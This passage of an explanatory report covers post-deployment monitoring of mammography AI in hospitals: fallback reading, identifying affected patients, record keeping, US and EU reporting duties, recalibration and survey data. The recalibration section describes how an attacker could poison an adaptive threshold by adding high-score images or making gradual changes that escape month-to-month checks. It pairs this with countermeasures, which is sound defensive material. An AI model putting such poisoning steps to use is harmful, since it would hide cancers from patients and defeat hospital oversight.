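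Returning to human reading requires staff. At the reading speed in the London study, a second reading of 5,000 mammograms a month would take about 35 hours. A service that has cut those hours cannot restore them quickly, so it needs an arrangement with other readers before it relies on the software.

The hospital then needs to find the patients whom the fault affected. It can list every case since the system was last known to work, by scanner, software version and threshold. If the fault shifted every score by the same amount, the hospital need not reread all of these cases. Suppose that a scanner lowered every score by 0.5 in the hypothetical test, and 10,000 people, 100 of them with the disease, have since had their results. The fault moved only people who scored between 0.5 and 1 from above the threshold to below it. About 925 people scored in that range, including all 15 whose disease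 the system missed because of the fault.

After a targeted attack, scores are unreliable because the attacker may have pushed them far below the threshold, so the review has to start from the access logs and file checks. In both cases, anyone rereading the images should not see the software's original result.

Hospitals cannot do this monitoring without the records. Luis and colleagues lost one trust's raw monitoring data because the platform kept them for only 30 days. A hospital in a programme that screens women every three years should keep scores, thresholds, software versions and access logs for longer than three years.

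The hospital should tell the maker promptly, since other hospitals may have the same fault, and tell patients whose results may have been wrong. If it suspects tampering, its security staff should preserve the files before anyone corrects them. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, US hospitals must report it to the maker, and they must also report deaths to the FDA. These duties do not cover software that is not legally a medical device.

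In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices after sale and to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. This second duty could apply to a surge in false alarms after an update, but ten hidden cancers would be unlikely to produce a detectable trend.

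### Recalibration on manipulated data

Automatic recalibration can shorten the time that a model uses the wrong threshold for patients. Feng and colleagues applied their monitoring method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The version without updates triggered a warning during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

But anyone who can add cases can also influence a system that learns from recent ones. The score-matching correction described earlier keeps the share of flagged patients constant, at 16.5% in the hypothetical screening service. If an attacker gets 25 images with very high scores into a batch of 500, those images take up 25 of the 83 places above the threshold, and the correction raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.2. Sensitivity for the other patients falls from 84.1% to about 79%, although their images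 are unchanged.

An attacker could make the changes gradually. If the system compares each month only with the previous one, each change may be too small to trigger a warning. Comparing every month with fixed reference data would reveal the accumulated change. The hospital can also limit how far the threshold may move without human approval, and recalibrate only on its own images.

Retraining on distorted outcomes is dangerous even without an attacker. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a model retrained on the records could learn that patients saved by treatment had been at low risk. It would then give similar patients lower scores, and doctors might not treat them. Feng and colleagues advise keeping the data used to update a model separate from the data used to monitor it.

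### How many hospitals monitor

Estimates of how many hospitals monitor their AI depend on what is counted. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. This seems to be the share, among hospitals using predictive AI, that monitored all or most of their models. In the American Hospital Association's survey, the share rises to 79% if hospitals that monitored only some or a few models are included, and another 18% did not know. These figures do not distinguish hospitals that check scores every day from those that review a report once a year.

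A small British study, *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, found less monitoring. It covered radiotherapy departments in eight NHS trusts, six of which used AI to outline organs before treatment. Only two reported auditing their use of it. The software does not diagnose disease, so the result may not apply to screening.

Regulators are still working out what to ask for. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. The document was not guidance, and comments closed in December 2025. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, which covers development through use, was previously on the agency's B-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*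 that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Monitoring is more difficult for products built on language models because the maker may rent the underlying model from another company. The FDA's August discussion paper suggests that makers may need to monitor that model as well as their own product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital can do basic monitoring itself by giving the product the same written cases every week, running each case several times, and counting the missed findings and false alarms. If the counts change, the product has probably changed.
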